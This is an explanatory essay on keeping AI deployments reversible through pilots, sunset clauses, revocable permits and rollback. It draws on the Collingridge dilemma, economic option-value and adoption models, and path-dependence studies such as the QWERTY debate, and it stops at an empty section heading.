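# Making AI deployments reversible: pilots, sunset clauses and revocable permits

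## What makes a deployment reversible

An AI deployment is reversible to the extent that someone can undo it cheaply, quickly and completely. Undoing it may mean restoring an earlier version, restricting what the system may do, or withdrawing it. Lawyers, engineers and managers determine much of a deployment's reversibility before launch, when they write the contract or permit, design the software and decide which staff to keep.

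A company that runs a chatbot feature on its own servers can switch it off within hours. Users lose a convenience, but the rest of the product works as before. Meta did something similar in July 2026 when it shut down an Instagram tool that let people generate images by mentioning public accounts. The company conceded that the feature had "missed the mark", as Miller (2026) reported in *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*. The tool had lasted a week, and an AI feature in Google Earth lasted a day, according to Stan (2026) in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*.

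Suppose a welfare agency has automated its eligibility decisions and dismissed the caseworkers who used to make them. The software may have an off switch as good as Meta's, but the agency cannot use it without harming claimants. New claims would arrive the next morning, nobody on the staff would know how to assess them, and claimants cannot wait for their rent money while the agency recruits.

### The instruments and their default rules

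Lawmakers, regulators and engineers have several tools to keep a deployment from ending up like the welfare agency's. The last column of the table gives the default rule, which is what happens if nobody makes a decision.

| Instrument | What it is | Who acts | What triggers action | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | A deployment limited in time, place or scale and meant to inform a later decision | The agency or firm that runs it | The end date or the evaluation results | It ends if its money or legal authority runs out; otherwise it drifts on |
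| Sunset clause | A provision that ends a law, permission or programme on a set date unless someone renews it | The legislature or other body that granted it | The approaching date | The law, permission or programme ends |
| Revocable permit | Permission to operate that an authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw on stated grounds | The licensing authority | A breach, an accident or another stated ground | The operator carries on |
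| Regulatory sandbox | A supervised, time-limited scheme for testing a product with a regulator, sometimes under relaxed rules | The regulator and the firm | The end of the test period or a breach of its terms | The test ends and the ordinary rules apply again |
| Rollback | A return to an earlier version, a narrower use or no use | The operator, sometimes under a regulator's order | A failed check, an incident or an order | The current version keeps running |

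Rollback is the act of undoing. The other four are arrangements that people make beforehand so that the act stays possible.

A deployment can be set to continue unless someone decides to end it (default continuation) or to end unless someone decides to renew it (default expiry). The choice matters most when decision-makers are busy, divided or short of evidence. A deadlocked legislature, for example, can neither repeal an ordinary statute nor renew an expiring one, so the first stays in force and the second lapses. Default expiry therefore leaves it to a system's supporters, rather than its critics, to gather evidence and votes, but a useful system may lapse because nobody acted to renew it.

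A permit does not always end on its expiry date. The United States Code's *Imposition of sanctions; determination of applications for licenses* (2017) keeps a federal licence for a continuing activity in force while a timely renewal application awaits the agency's final decision. The Arizona Legislature's *Licenses; renewal; revocation; suspension; annulment; withdrawal* extends this period after a refusal, letting the company keep its old licence until the deadline for seeking court review or a later date that the court sets. With a two-year permit and a slow regulator, an AI company in such a jurisdiction could operate well into a third year before the regulator decides whether to renew the permit.

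The federal provision also slows withdrawal. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must give the holder written notice of the facts at issue and a chance to comply. It can move faster in cases of wilful misconduct or when public health, interest or safety requires it.

Authorities can also choose how severely to intervene. Revocation ends a permit, while suspension stops operation but allows reinstatement, as when California suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. A targeted restriction limits one part of an operation, such as fleet size, roads, speed or weather, and lets the rest continue. An authority that can only revoke a permit may hesitate to act on a moderate fault.

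Engineers write default rules too. An Australian government technical standard, *Implement rollout and safe rollback mechanisms*, recommends that agencies automate the return to the last stable version for critical failures they have defined in advance. A person analyses any other failure, including one that nobody foresaw, and decides what to do.

### Five conditions for a real rollback

Pilots, sunset clauses and revocable permits remove a system only if someone detects the problem, someone has the authority to act, the operator can stop the system, a fallback exists, and the decision withstands opposition.

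Failures can go undetected. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 works on control over AI and institutional learning, describes how trade-secret rules impede inspection and how employees who depend on their jobs hold back from reporting problems. Managers may then assume the system is working because they hear no complaints. At the welfare agency, a claimant wrongly refused by the system may never learn that software made the decision, and the caseworkers who might have spotted the pattern have left.

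The evidence must then reach someone with the power to act on it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades outside authority over AI systems on a four-step scale. For the top grade, a body needs statutory power to correct, modify or halt the system, and a record of having used it. The grade "strained" covers arrangements where correction depends mainly on voluntary compliance or internal channels, and "failing" covers those with no external mechanism. Requiring a record of use is strict, because a new regulator with ample powers and no incidents yet would miss the top grade even though, as Tran points out, an institution can have a credible way to correct a system before it needs to use it.

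Whether the operator can stop the system is largely an engineering matter. A provider that hosts its own model controls every running copy, but it loses that control if it releases the model for download. The welfare agency may find that its supplier built the eligibility model into the same software that issues the payments. *Manage*, a chapter of the risk-management playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests that organisations set thresholds for bypassing or deactivating a system, assign responsibility for doing so, and work out the upstream and downstream consequences. NIST is revising the framework the playbook is based on.

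A fallback is the people, process or older system that can take over. Organisations easily overstate their fallback. Tran counts a tested migration, a funded continuity plan and retained expertise as real evidence of an alternative, and a list of other vendors or a contractual right to terminate as weaker evidence. Retaining staff and testing a migration cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong, so a manager under budget pressure always has a reason to cut them.

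Opposition to withdrawal comes last in the sequence, but it usually starts building at launch. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* traces it to a mismatch between an innovation's benefits, which tend to be concrete, immediate and private, and its harms, which tend to be diffuse, delayed and collective. By the time the harms are visible, firms and users have an interest in keeping the technology and know what they stand to lose. Some will have a good case. Patients who rely on a diagnostic tool, for example, may have sound medical reasons to keep it.

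One missing condition is enough to block a rollback. Tran illustrates this with two imaginary hospitals that both keep their systems. In the first, an oversight committee can order a system suspended, but the hospital has no safe way to run the service without it. In the second, switching to another system is technically easy, but no responsible body has to consider a substantiated complaint.

If each of the five conditions had a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 59 per cent of the time (0.9^5). In practice, the conditions are not independent. When the welfare agency dismissed its caseworkers, for example, it lost both its fallback and its best means of detecting problems.

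### The Collingridge dilemma

The five conditions also tend to hold at different times. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as writing that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". In the welfare agency's first month of automation, the caseworkers are still there and nobody has seen a wrongful refusal. Three years later, the caseworkers are gone and lawyers have collected hundreds of wrongful refusals.

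In between, the technology undergoes what Collingridge called entrenchment: other technologies and organisations adjust to it until changing it means changing them as well. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. Genus and Stirling recount that he studied nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, and from these identified warning signs of high control costs: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

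He also described how a commitment can create the evidence that supports it. Energy planners forecast high growth in demand and build for it, consumers use more because supply is plentiful, and the forecast appears to have been right.

When nobody knows the control cost in advance, he therefore recommends choosing options with low fixed costs, keeping alternatives available, and favouring many small units over a few very large ones. This sacrifices economies of scale. A welfare agency that automated one district and kept caseworkers in the others would pay more in salaries, but it would still have people who could take the work back.

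The dilemma has critics, including Collingridge himself. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, trace it to three assumptions, about time, knowledge and who has the power to steer a technology, and note that Collingridge is vague about what counts as "early" and "late". Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as insurmountable, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) stresses this point for AI, where continuous deployment in critical services can embed a fault before anyone recognises it. Liebert and Schmidt worry, however, that anyone who applied Collingridge's criteria strictly might end up developing no new technology.

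Technologies have proved easier to control since 1980 than the most pessimistic reading of the dilemma would predict. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civil aviation and, more controversially, civilian nuclear power as successes. Their operators built in layers of redundancy, and the risks were concentrated in standardised designs or a few competently managed facilities. Regulators have also coped well with new technologies whose dangers came through familiar physical routes such as air pollution. They have had more trouble where the risk depends on how people respond to an innovation, or where the capability is diffuse and hard to define. Many uses of AI look like these harder cases. Yet a hosted feature that its owner can delete within a week avoids the later half of the dilemma, entrenchment, almost entirely, so knowing only that a deployment uses AI is little help in predicting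 how entrenched it will become.

### Undoing the system and undoing its effects

Switching a system off leaves its past decisions in place. In a study of underground nuclear waste disposal, Bergen says reversibility depends on being able to stop the further development and deployment of a technology and to undo its undesirable outcomes. Meta met the first condition when it withdrew the Instagram tool, but it could not recall images that users had already saved or shared. If the welfare agency shut its system down, it would still have to find the people it had wrongly refused, pay them, and correct any records that other offices had copied. Researchers use the term "algorithmic imprint" for what remains in records, rules, habits and people after an algorithm is gone.

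Both abilities weaken with time, as in the nuclear case. Operators can retrieve waste packages fairly easily at first. Retrieval gets harder once they seal the packages in place and backfill the tunnels, and it is no longer realistic once they close the repository. Bergen explains the wider commitment to underground disposal through what he calls micro-irreversibilities, small steps that are each somewhat difficult to undo. Where the steps depend on one another, reversing one means reversing several. They can include regulations, professional habits and an institution's public commitments, which can tie people to a technology they have hardly begun to use.

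Undoing an AI system's effects can require different precautions from shutting it down. NIST suggests that organisations preserve materials for forensic, regulatory and legal review when they deactivate a system. An agency that deleted its decision logs along with the software would have stopped the system but could not tell whose claims to reopen.

### Kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence on reversibility bears on only some of the five conditions. Formal models can put a value on keeping a choice open, under assumptions about costs and learning that may not hold for real agencies. Historical studies trace entrenchment over decades, mostly in older technologies. Engineering records and permit files detail how operators and regulators stopped particular systems, but they cover few organisations. Legislative records and sandbox evaluations show what happened when time limits expired, and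 seldom whether the deployment deserved to continue. Experiments that take AI away from people can measure lost skill, but they don't test whether anyone would have had the authority to take it away. Votes record acceptance or refusal, not whether the fallback would have worked.

Collections of withdrawn algorithms come closest to answering the question, but what they include depends on their definitions. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) treats abandonment as a decision by those in charge to discontinue a harmful system, usually after people with less power call for it. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) count any organisational decision to stop building or using an AI system, and many of the reasons they found had little to do with ethics. A system may therefore have been cancelled because oversight worked or because a budget was cut. Tran argues that to tell which,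 a researcher has to trace how knowledge of the problem shaped an authorised decision and whether the means to carry it out still existed. Few records of any kind contain all of this information.

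## Formal models of what the ability to undo is worth

Economists have modelled what an organisation gains by paying to keep a deployment reversible, as when a welfare agency keeps caseworkers on salary as a fallback. The inputs are mostly guesses, so the agency cannot use any of these models to calculate how many caseworkers to keep, but it can use them to see what that number depends on. The models differ on whether people learn of harm by waiting or only by using the system.

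### Option value

The idea comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked how a government should judge a project that it cannot undo. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible project too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

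Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the Arrow and Fisher model in its simplest form. A government can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods, and development is permanent. At the start it does not know what the land will be worth later, but it finds out before the second period begins. If it has already developed the land, the news comes too late to matter. If it has preserved the land, it can look at the news and pick the better use. Option value is the gain from choosing after the news instead of before:

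option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

P and D are the second-period values of preserved and developed land, and E is the average over the possible outcomes. The result is never negative, because a government that chooses later can always make the choice it would have made earlier.

The same calculation applies to software. Suppose a system brings a benefit of 1 a year and has a one-in-five chance of being harmful, in which case it also does 4 a year in damage. An agency that has to commit now to running it next year expects a net benefit of 0.2 (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3). An agency that can wait until it knows whether the system is harmful runs it if it is safe and switches it off if it is not, so it expects 0.8. The option value is the difference, 0.6.

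The benefits of going ahead can outweigh option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, used the partly hypothetical example of clearing land in Jalisco, Mexico, that is home to a wild relative of maize breeders might use to create a perennial crop. They put the expected future benefits of clearing the land at $3.111 billion and of preserving it at $0.763 billion. A planner comparing only those averages would clear the land for any immediate gain. The option value was $0.328 billion, so clearing was worthwhile only if the immediate gain exceeded that amount.

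Fisher also showed that this quantity is mathematically the same as the value Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck had found in a firm's right to postpone an investment. That right is valuable only if the firm learns something in the meantime and is still free to act on it. A pilot therefore has option value only if people evaluate it and can still switch the system off.

Later work found exceptions to the case for holding back. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, point to another exception, when some development is needed to produce the information. Fisher and Hanemann had ruled this out by assuming that botanists could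 study the wild maize without clearing any of its habitat. It is less clear whether anyone can study the harms of AI without deploying it.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Every sector using it then suffers damage greater than the benefit and would be better off switching back, but with probability η (eta) it cannot. People learn about the risk only as time passes. Each year without a disaster makes them a little more confident that none is coming, however many sectors have adopted the technology.

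A sector should adopt when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being stuck later:

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gO) + (h − α)N/(ρ − gN)]

N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, gN and gO are their growth rates, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. h is the damage per unit of quality (the paper uses δ, but the next model uses that symbol for something else), and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is the immediate gain in output. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come and λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, so μλ is the risk of one striking now. The bracket is the loss from being stuck with the new technology, which is the old technology's output lost for good plus the amount by which damage continues to exceed benefit.

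η multiplies the whole right side, so the expected loss falls to zero as η does. The sector should then adopt the new technology as soon as it produces more than the old one, however large the damage might be.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the condition with a 20 per cent initial chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. The new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and the old one at 2 per cent, and half the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back. On these figures full adoption takes about 40 years. Lowering η in the same condition shows how much of that delay comes from the difficulty of switching back.

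| Chance that a sector cannot switch back (η) | First sector adopts | Last sector adopts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | After about 18 years | After about 43 years |
| 5% | After about 4 years | After about 15 years |
| 0% | At once | At once |

In the first row, the estimated chance of a disaster has fallen from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent by the time the earliest sectors adopt. Adoption starts with the sectors where damage would be lowest, and it speeds up as confidence grows.

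It can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it grows faster. When Acemoglu and Lensman raise the new technology's growth rate to 3.8 per cent, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because they assume that damage grows in step with capability. But in sectors where damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth brings adoption forward.

In this model, unregulated companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. The tax that would correct this is proportional to η, so a sector with half the risk of being stuck would pay half as much. A regulator who cannot set a separate tax for each sector could instead bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leave the others free to use it. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, though it involves no supervised testing.

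### Learning by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected to an earlier version of the model on the grounds that early adoption, especially if selective, may help people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman accept this possibility and leave it to future work. Gans (2024) builds a model based on this possibility in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*.

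A planner chooses how widely to deploy a system in the first of two periods, sees whether any harm has been discovered, and then chooses again. Full deployment brings a benefit b in each period, along with damage d if the system is harmful. The damage exceeds the benefit, so the planner would withdraw a system known to be harmful. The planner initially puts the chance that the system is harmful at μ, and values second-period gains and losses at a fraction δ of first-period ones. The critical assumption is that the chance of discovering harm equals the scale of deployment, x. A harmful system is therefore always discovered at full deployment, half the time at half scale, and never if it is not deployed.

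Take b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, and suppose the planner can withdraw the system completely. Full deployment is worth b − μd in the first period. In the second, the system keeps running only if it has proved safe, which has probability 1 − μ. The total is:

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

With a one-in-three chance of harm, the expected loss in the first period is 0.33 and the expected gain in the second is 0.6, for a total of about +0.27. The planner should accept the expected first-period loss in order to learn whether to continue.

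Setting the total to zero gives the highest chance of harm at which full deployment is worthwhile:

μ = (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

This comes to about 0.39. Gans's January 2024 draft gives the denominator as d − δb, which would raise the threshold to 0.61. That is a sign error, since the draft's own payoff expression equals −0.55 at a 50 per cent chance of harm. Correcting it shrinks the range of cases in which a planner should deploy but doesn't change the direction of the argument. The abstract of the published version, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025), also concludes that reversibility strengthens the case for moving faster.

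Now suppose that whatever the planner deploys in the first period has to keep running in the second. If the planner intends to expand to full scale unless bad news arrives, the expected payoff is:

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) × x(1 − x)

The first part is the payoff the planner would expect without learning anything. The second is the value of learning, which depends on x(1 − x), the chance of exposing harm multiplied by the share of the deployment still uncommitted. At full scale, the planner is sure to discover any harm but has no uncommitted share left to withhold. The payoff is highest when x = ½ + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b)), if this is a feasible share and yields more than deploying nothing. With a one-in-five chance of harm, the best share is about 69 per cent. (The draft's printed formula gives 94 per cent, which yields less under the draft's own payoff expression.) With a one-in-three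 chance, every level of deployment loses money, so the planner should deploy nothing.

| Chance of harm | Best first-period deployment if reversible | Best if irreversible | Gain from reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | Full (worth 0.92) | 69% (worth 0.43) | 0.49 |
| 1 in 3 | Full (worth 0.27) | None (worth 0) | 0.27 |
| 2 in 5 | None (worth 0) | None (worth 0) | 0 |

The last column gives the most that the planner should pay to make the system reversible, relative to one period's full benefit. If the welfare agency's software had a one-in-five chance of being harmful, and these figures applied, keeping a working fallback would be worth up to about half of what the software saves in a year. Reversibility is worth nothing when harm is impossible or so likely that nobody should deploy the system. When the chance of harm is between roughly 0.29 and 0.39, the planner should deploy the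 system everywhere if it can be undone, and otherwise not at all.

In the model, when the chance of harm is one in three, a reversible deployment at a third of full scale is worth −0.11, and no scale below about 53 per cent beats doing nothing, because a small deployment does some damage and usually fails to expose the problem. This result depends on the assumption that discovery rises in proportion to scale. If a pilot at 5 per cent of full scale could expose harm reliably, it would be worth about 0.58, more than twice as much as full deployment. The size of a pilot therefore matters less than whether its sites, users and measurements would reveal the harm.

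In a newspaper-style essay, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) similarly calls for more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, arrive at a two-stage policy by a different argument. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a sandbox experiment, then uses the results to decide whether to release the algorithm or withdraw it. They find that taxes alone cannot do as well, because developers differ in how risky they think their systems are and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs.

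Whether waiting or use reveals more depends on the harm. Gans argues that laboratory testing works for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, as many drugs and building materials do. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product. A test of generative AI in schools might find that pupils lose motivation because assessment has become harder, but miss the new ways of learning that they develop over several years. It could also miss a harm that takes as long to develop. Acemoglu and Lensman's model is the better guide for faults that testers can find before launch, and Gans's is better for faults that depend on how claimants and caseworkers adapt to the software.

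### Limits for companies that know more than regulators

In both models the planner sees all the evidence, but a regulator usually sees less than the company it regulates. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a regulator who cannot observe what a firm is learning about its technology and does not know how quickly the firm learns, or whether it learns at all. The two sides start with the same estimate of the risk, but at any estimate the firm wants to go further with the technology than the regulator, perhaps because other people bear part of the harm. The regulator looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result, however the firm learns.

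Under the best rule, the firm pays a fixed fee to enter, experiments without further charge up to a hard quota, and then stops. The regulator sets the fee at what the firm would expect to gain if it learned nothing, so the firm is always willing to take part. Because there are no further charges, the firm is free to stop early if the news is bad. The firm is keener to continue than the regulator, so whenever the firm wants to stop, the regulator does too.

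The quota guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the firm is confident enough to continue but the regulator, holding the same belief, would not be. Suppose a firm gains 1 for each unit it deploys if its system is safe and loses 3 if it is harmful, and both sides think the system is 80 per cent likely to be safe. The firm expects to gain 0.2 per unit, so it wants to expand without limit. The regulator counts the same gains and losses, plus an extra loss of 0.1 times the square of the number of units if the system is harmful. Without fee income, the regulator would stop at 5 units, and at 100 units it would expect to lose 180. Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's formula, the quota is 10 units and the fee is 2. The quota is higher than 5 because the fee transfers the firm's expected gain to the regulator. If the regulator did not value fee income, the quota would drop to 5.

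The worst case for a regulator without a quota is one where harm would come as a single event, such as a market crash. As long as no such event occurs, the firm becomes just confident enough to continue, and the regulator cannot distinguish it from a firm with strong evidence of safety. A tax that rises in proportion to the project's scale does not solve this problem, but one that rises steeply enough can.

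A fixed quota would also hold back technologies that prove safe. If the regulator learns too, the best quota depends on the regulator's own evidence rather than the firm's assurances, and it loosens or tightens as the regulator becomes more or less confident. Regulators therefore have a reason to employ people who can test systems themselves, since without their own evidence they have no basis for changing the limit. California's limits on robotaxi fleets are quotas of this kind.

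Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that development cannot be undone, because nobody can unlearn how to build something. Their quota therefore prevents the next step but does not reverse earlier ones. A quota on deployment caps how much an authority might later have to roll back, so it is most useful where rollback might not work.

### When rollback fails, harm comes late or damage lasts

In Gans's model, the planner always withdraws a harmful system, but real authorities may hesitate, lack the power to act or face too much opposition. In the one-in-three example, a harmful system that keeps running causes a net loss of 3 in the second period, or 2.7 after discounting. Since the system is harmful a third of the time, full deployment is worth 0.27 minus 0.9 times the chance that withdrawal fails. If that chance exceeds about 30 per cent, the planner should not deploy at all.

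The chance that withdrawal fails could easily exceed 30 per cent. If the five conditions for a rollback each had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, withdrawal would fail about 41 per cent of the time, and full deployment would be worth about −0.10. A planner who relied on the permit's revocation clause and ignored the other conditions would have expected +0.27 and gone ahead.

A quota or a sunset clause offers some protection here because it takes effect without a new decision, but only while the authority keeps to the rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive quota changes only when the regulator gets new evidence, whereas a regulator under pressure from a company and its customers may raise a limit without any.

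Harms that appear late change the calculation in the same way as failed withdrawals. If full deployment reveals that a system is harmful less than about 70 per cent of the time in the first period, deployment is no longer the better choice in the one-in-three case. In both Gans's model and Acemoglu and Lensman's, people treat a period without visible harm as evidence of safety, which is a mistake if the harm could not have appeared yet.

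*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) describes a harm of this sort. Junior workers do early-career tasks alongside experienced colleagues and so pick up skills that are hard to write down. When firms automate those tasks, fewer juniors learn these skills, and the harm falls on later generations of workers. An evaluation after two years might show only the gain in output.

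The ability to switch back can decay over the same period. *The AI Skill Trap* models workers whose expertise fades with heavy AI use until rebuilding it would cost more than they could recover in the rest of their careers. Acemoglu and Lensman hold η constant, but if skills fade this way it would rise with every year of use, so the later a harm was discovered, the lower the chance of switching back would be. Gans recommends public funding for several different AI designs, partly because regulators who discover a harm late may find that the dominant design has no workable competitor.

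Some damage continues after a system is withdrawn. In Gans's model the damage stops on withdrawal, and in Acemoglu and Lensman's a sector that can switch back avoids it altogether. But a claimant whom the welfare agency wrongly refused may already have lost a home. If more than about 22 per cent of the damage continued into the second period despite withdrawal, full deployment in the one-in-three example would again have negative value. In the extreme case, where all the damage continues whether or not the system runs, switching it off only gives up the benefit, and compensation and corrected records would do more good.

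### Does revocable permission deter investment?

The models above leave out what a company spends before it can deploy anything. Pindyck (1990) explains in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that firms cannot recover most investment spending, which makes them especially sensitive to risk, and that they can often wait for more information before they commit. A revocable permit keeps the public's options open by adding to the company's risk.

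Suppose a company has to spend 1.5 to set up a service that earns 1 a year for two years. With the same discount factor of 0.9, the revenue is worth 1.9 and the profit is 0.4. A one-in-three chance of losing the permit after the first year cuts the expected profit to 0.1. If the chance is one in two, the company expects to lose 0.05 and does not invest.

Gans supports the objection with evidence from medical implants. Galasso and Luo found in 2022 that patenting on implants fell by 35 per cent after it began to look as though the law might extend product liability. This is good evidence that legal uncertainty can suppress innovation, but weak evidence about permits, because liability makes a company pay for harm it has already caused, while revocation takes away future revenue. Patents also measure only inventive activity, so the fall does not show how many useful products patients lost or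 how many dangerous ones they avoided.

Legal risk can also change what companies invent. Gans cites another study by Galasso and Luo (2021) as finding that industry can respond to concerns about harm by developing technologies that reduce the risk. A company that fears losing its permit has a similar reason to invest in monitoring and safer designs, though permits may not have this effect in practice.

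Some deterrence may be desirable. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt too quickly because others bear part of the damage. The company in the example also adopts too quickly if its revenue equals the whole benefit of the service and it pays for none of the damage. It still invests when there is a one-in-three chance that the system is harmful and the authority withdraws it, because its expected profit is 0.1. Society's expected loss is about 1.23, which is the set-up cost of 1.5 minus the 0.27 from Gans's model, so the threat of revocation deters the company too little.

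The objection is stronger when an authority might withdraw a safe system. If the company also faced a one-in-four chance that a new administration would cancel a permit for a harmless service, its chance of keeping the permit would fall to one in two, and it would not invest. This extra risk would not protect the public. Pindyck stresses stability and credibility for governments that want to encourage investment. A permit that ties revocation to specified evidence of harm offers more of both than one that an official can cancel at will. Koh and Sanguanmoo's fixed quota is also predictable, while their adaptive quota gives up some predictability so that the regulator can respond to what it learns.

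Companies can also reduce their own exposure. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models AI firms that choose between cheap, reversible patches and expensive, less reversible changes of direction. Debt distorts the timing of changes of direction but does not affect patches, and the cost of switching limits the distortion. The model concerns lenders, not regulators, but the same reasoning suggests that a company renting general-purpose servers would lose less if its permit were revoked than one that has built a fleet of specialised vehicles.

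## Historical and political studies of why choices persist

Fading skills are one reason a system gets harder to leave the longer people use it. Economists, historians and political scientists have studied several other reasons under the name path dependence, which means that early choices make it harder to change course later. Most of their cases are old, such as typewriters and farm subsidies, but a welfare agency also finds a new system harder to leave as its staff, records and suppliers adjust to it.

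### How a few early adopters can decide the outcome

A railway gains more from a track gauge when more of the lines it connects to use the same one, an example from the economic history article *Path Dependence*. Economists say such a technology has increasing returns, because each adoption makes it more attractive to the next adopter. In a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur showed that when returns are increasing, early chance events can determine which technology takes the market. He published the best-known version of the model in 1989.

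Adopters in the model arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever of two technologies is worth more to it at that moment. Suppose the adopters are welfare agencies choosing between eligibility systems A and B. Half the agencies favour A, valuing it at 10 and B at 7, and the other half do the reverse. Each time an agency chooses a system, that system becomes worth 1 more to later agencies, because the supplier fixes more faults and more caseworkers know how to use it. If both systems are worth the same to an agency, it chooses the one it originally favoured.

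At first every agency chooses the system it favours, so the gap between A and B rises and falls at random. Once A is four agencies ahead, however, even agencies that favour B get more from A, so every later agency chooses A.

| A's lead over B | Chance that A takes the market | Subsidy needed for an agency that favours B to choose B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | None |
| 2 | 75% | None |
| 4 | 100% | 1 |
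| 20 | 100% | 17 |
| 100 | 100% | 97 |

It takes 16 agencies on average for one system to gain a lead of four. If a thousand agencies eventually buy a system, the chance order in which the first few arrive determines what all the others use.

The system that wins may not be the better one. Suppose that when A has 100 users and B has 6, B's supplier redesigns it so that it is worth 50 to any agency before counting the value added by other users. The next agency still gets at least 107 from A and only 56 from B. If all 106 earlier agencies had been using the new B, the next agency would have got 156 from it.

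The last column of the table is relevant to Gans's proposal to fund several AI designs, which would cost far less before one design took the lead. But in Arthur's model adopters choose once and never leave, so it explains why newcomers join the leading design but not why existing users stay with it.

### QWERTY and its critics

The typewriter keyboard is the standard example of users staying with an existing technology. David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) recounts how Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine to stop it jamming, and how Remington took over its manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival machines with more sensible layouts soon appeared.

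In the late 1880s, typists began to type by touch, and they learned on Remington's QWERTY layout. Businesses bought the keyboard that typists already knew, which gave new typists more reason to learn it. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY.

David also concluded that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on a keyboard layout co-designed by August Dvorak, and their faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

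Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing tests and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report that Dvorak himself, then a naval officer, conducted and wrote up a 1944 Navy study and stood to earn licence fees if the layout caught on. In 1956 the US government published a controlled test of 20 typists, which concluded that the results could not justify switching federal employees to Dvorak's layout.

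The ten-day figure is also hard to reconcile with how employers behaved. David explains that employers had little reason to teach typists a skill they could take elsewhere. But if the figure were right, an employer whose typists stayed for even a month would have gained by teaching them.

Galbraith and Kay also deny that the layout was an accident. The metal arms of Sholes's machine tended to jam when neighbouring ones rose in quick succession, so he placed letters side by side that rarely occur together in English. In a Mark Twain book of 145,000 words, his layout produces 146 of these risky pairs and Dvorak's produces 2,358. This is good evidence that QWERTY suited the early machines, but jamming cannot explain why people still use it on computers. Galbraith and Kay argue that a new layout would now be at best a minor improvement, too small to justify changing. That argument still relies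 partly on switching costs, since even a minor improvement would be worth having if nobody had to relearn how to type.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the past influences the present. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a magazine version of their argument, distinguishes this from the stronger claim that markets lock people into choices that are no longer appropriate. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a 2009 laboratory experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of participants persisting with an inferior product, which is evidence against the stronger claim. But the participants had not spent years learning to use the product, so the experiment is a weak guide to organisations whose staff have.

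David's explanation of why the manufacturers gave way still holds despite these criticisms. Once people have trained on a system and bought equipment to match, it becomes harder to leave, and even rival suppliers may conform to it. But the criticisms do refute his claim that the surviving system was the worse one, at least for keyboards. An agency deciding whether to withdraw an AI system therefore cannot treat its long use as evidence that it works well or that the agency is stuck with a bad one.

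### Why policies outlast their reasons

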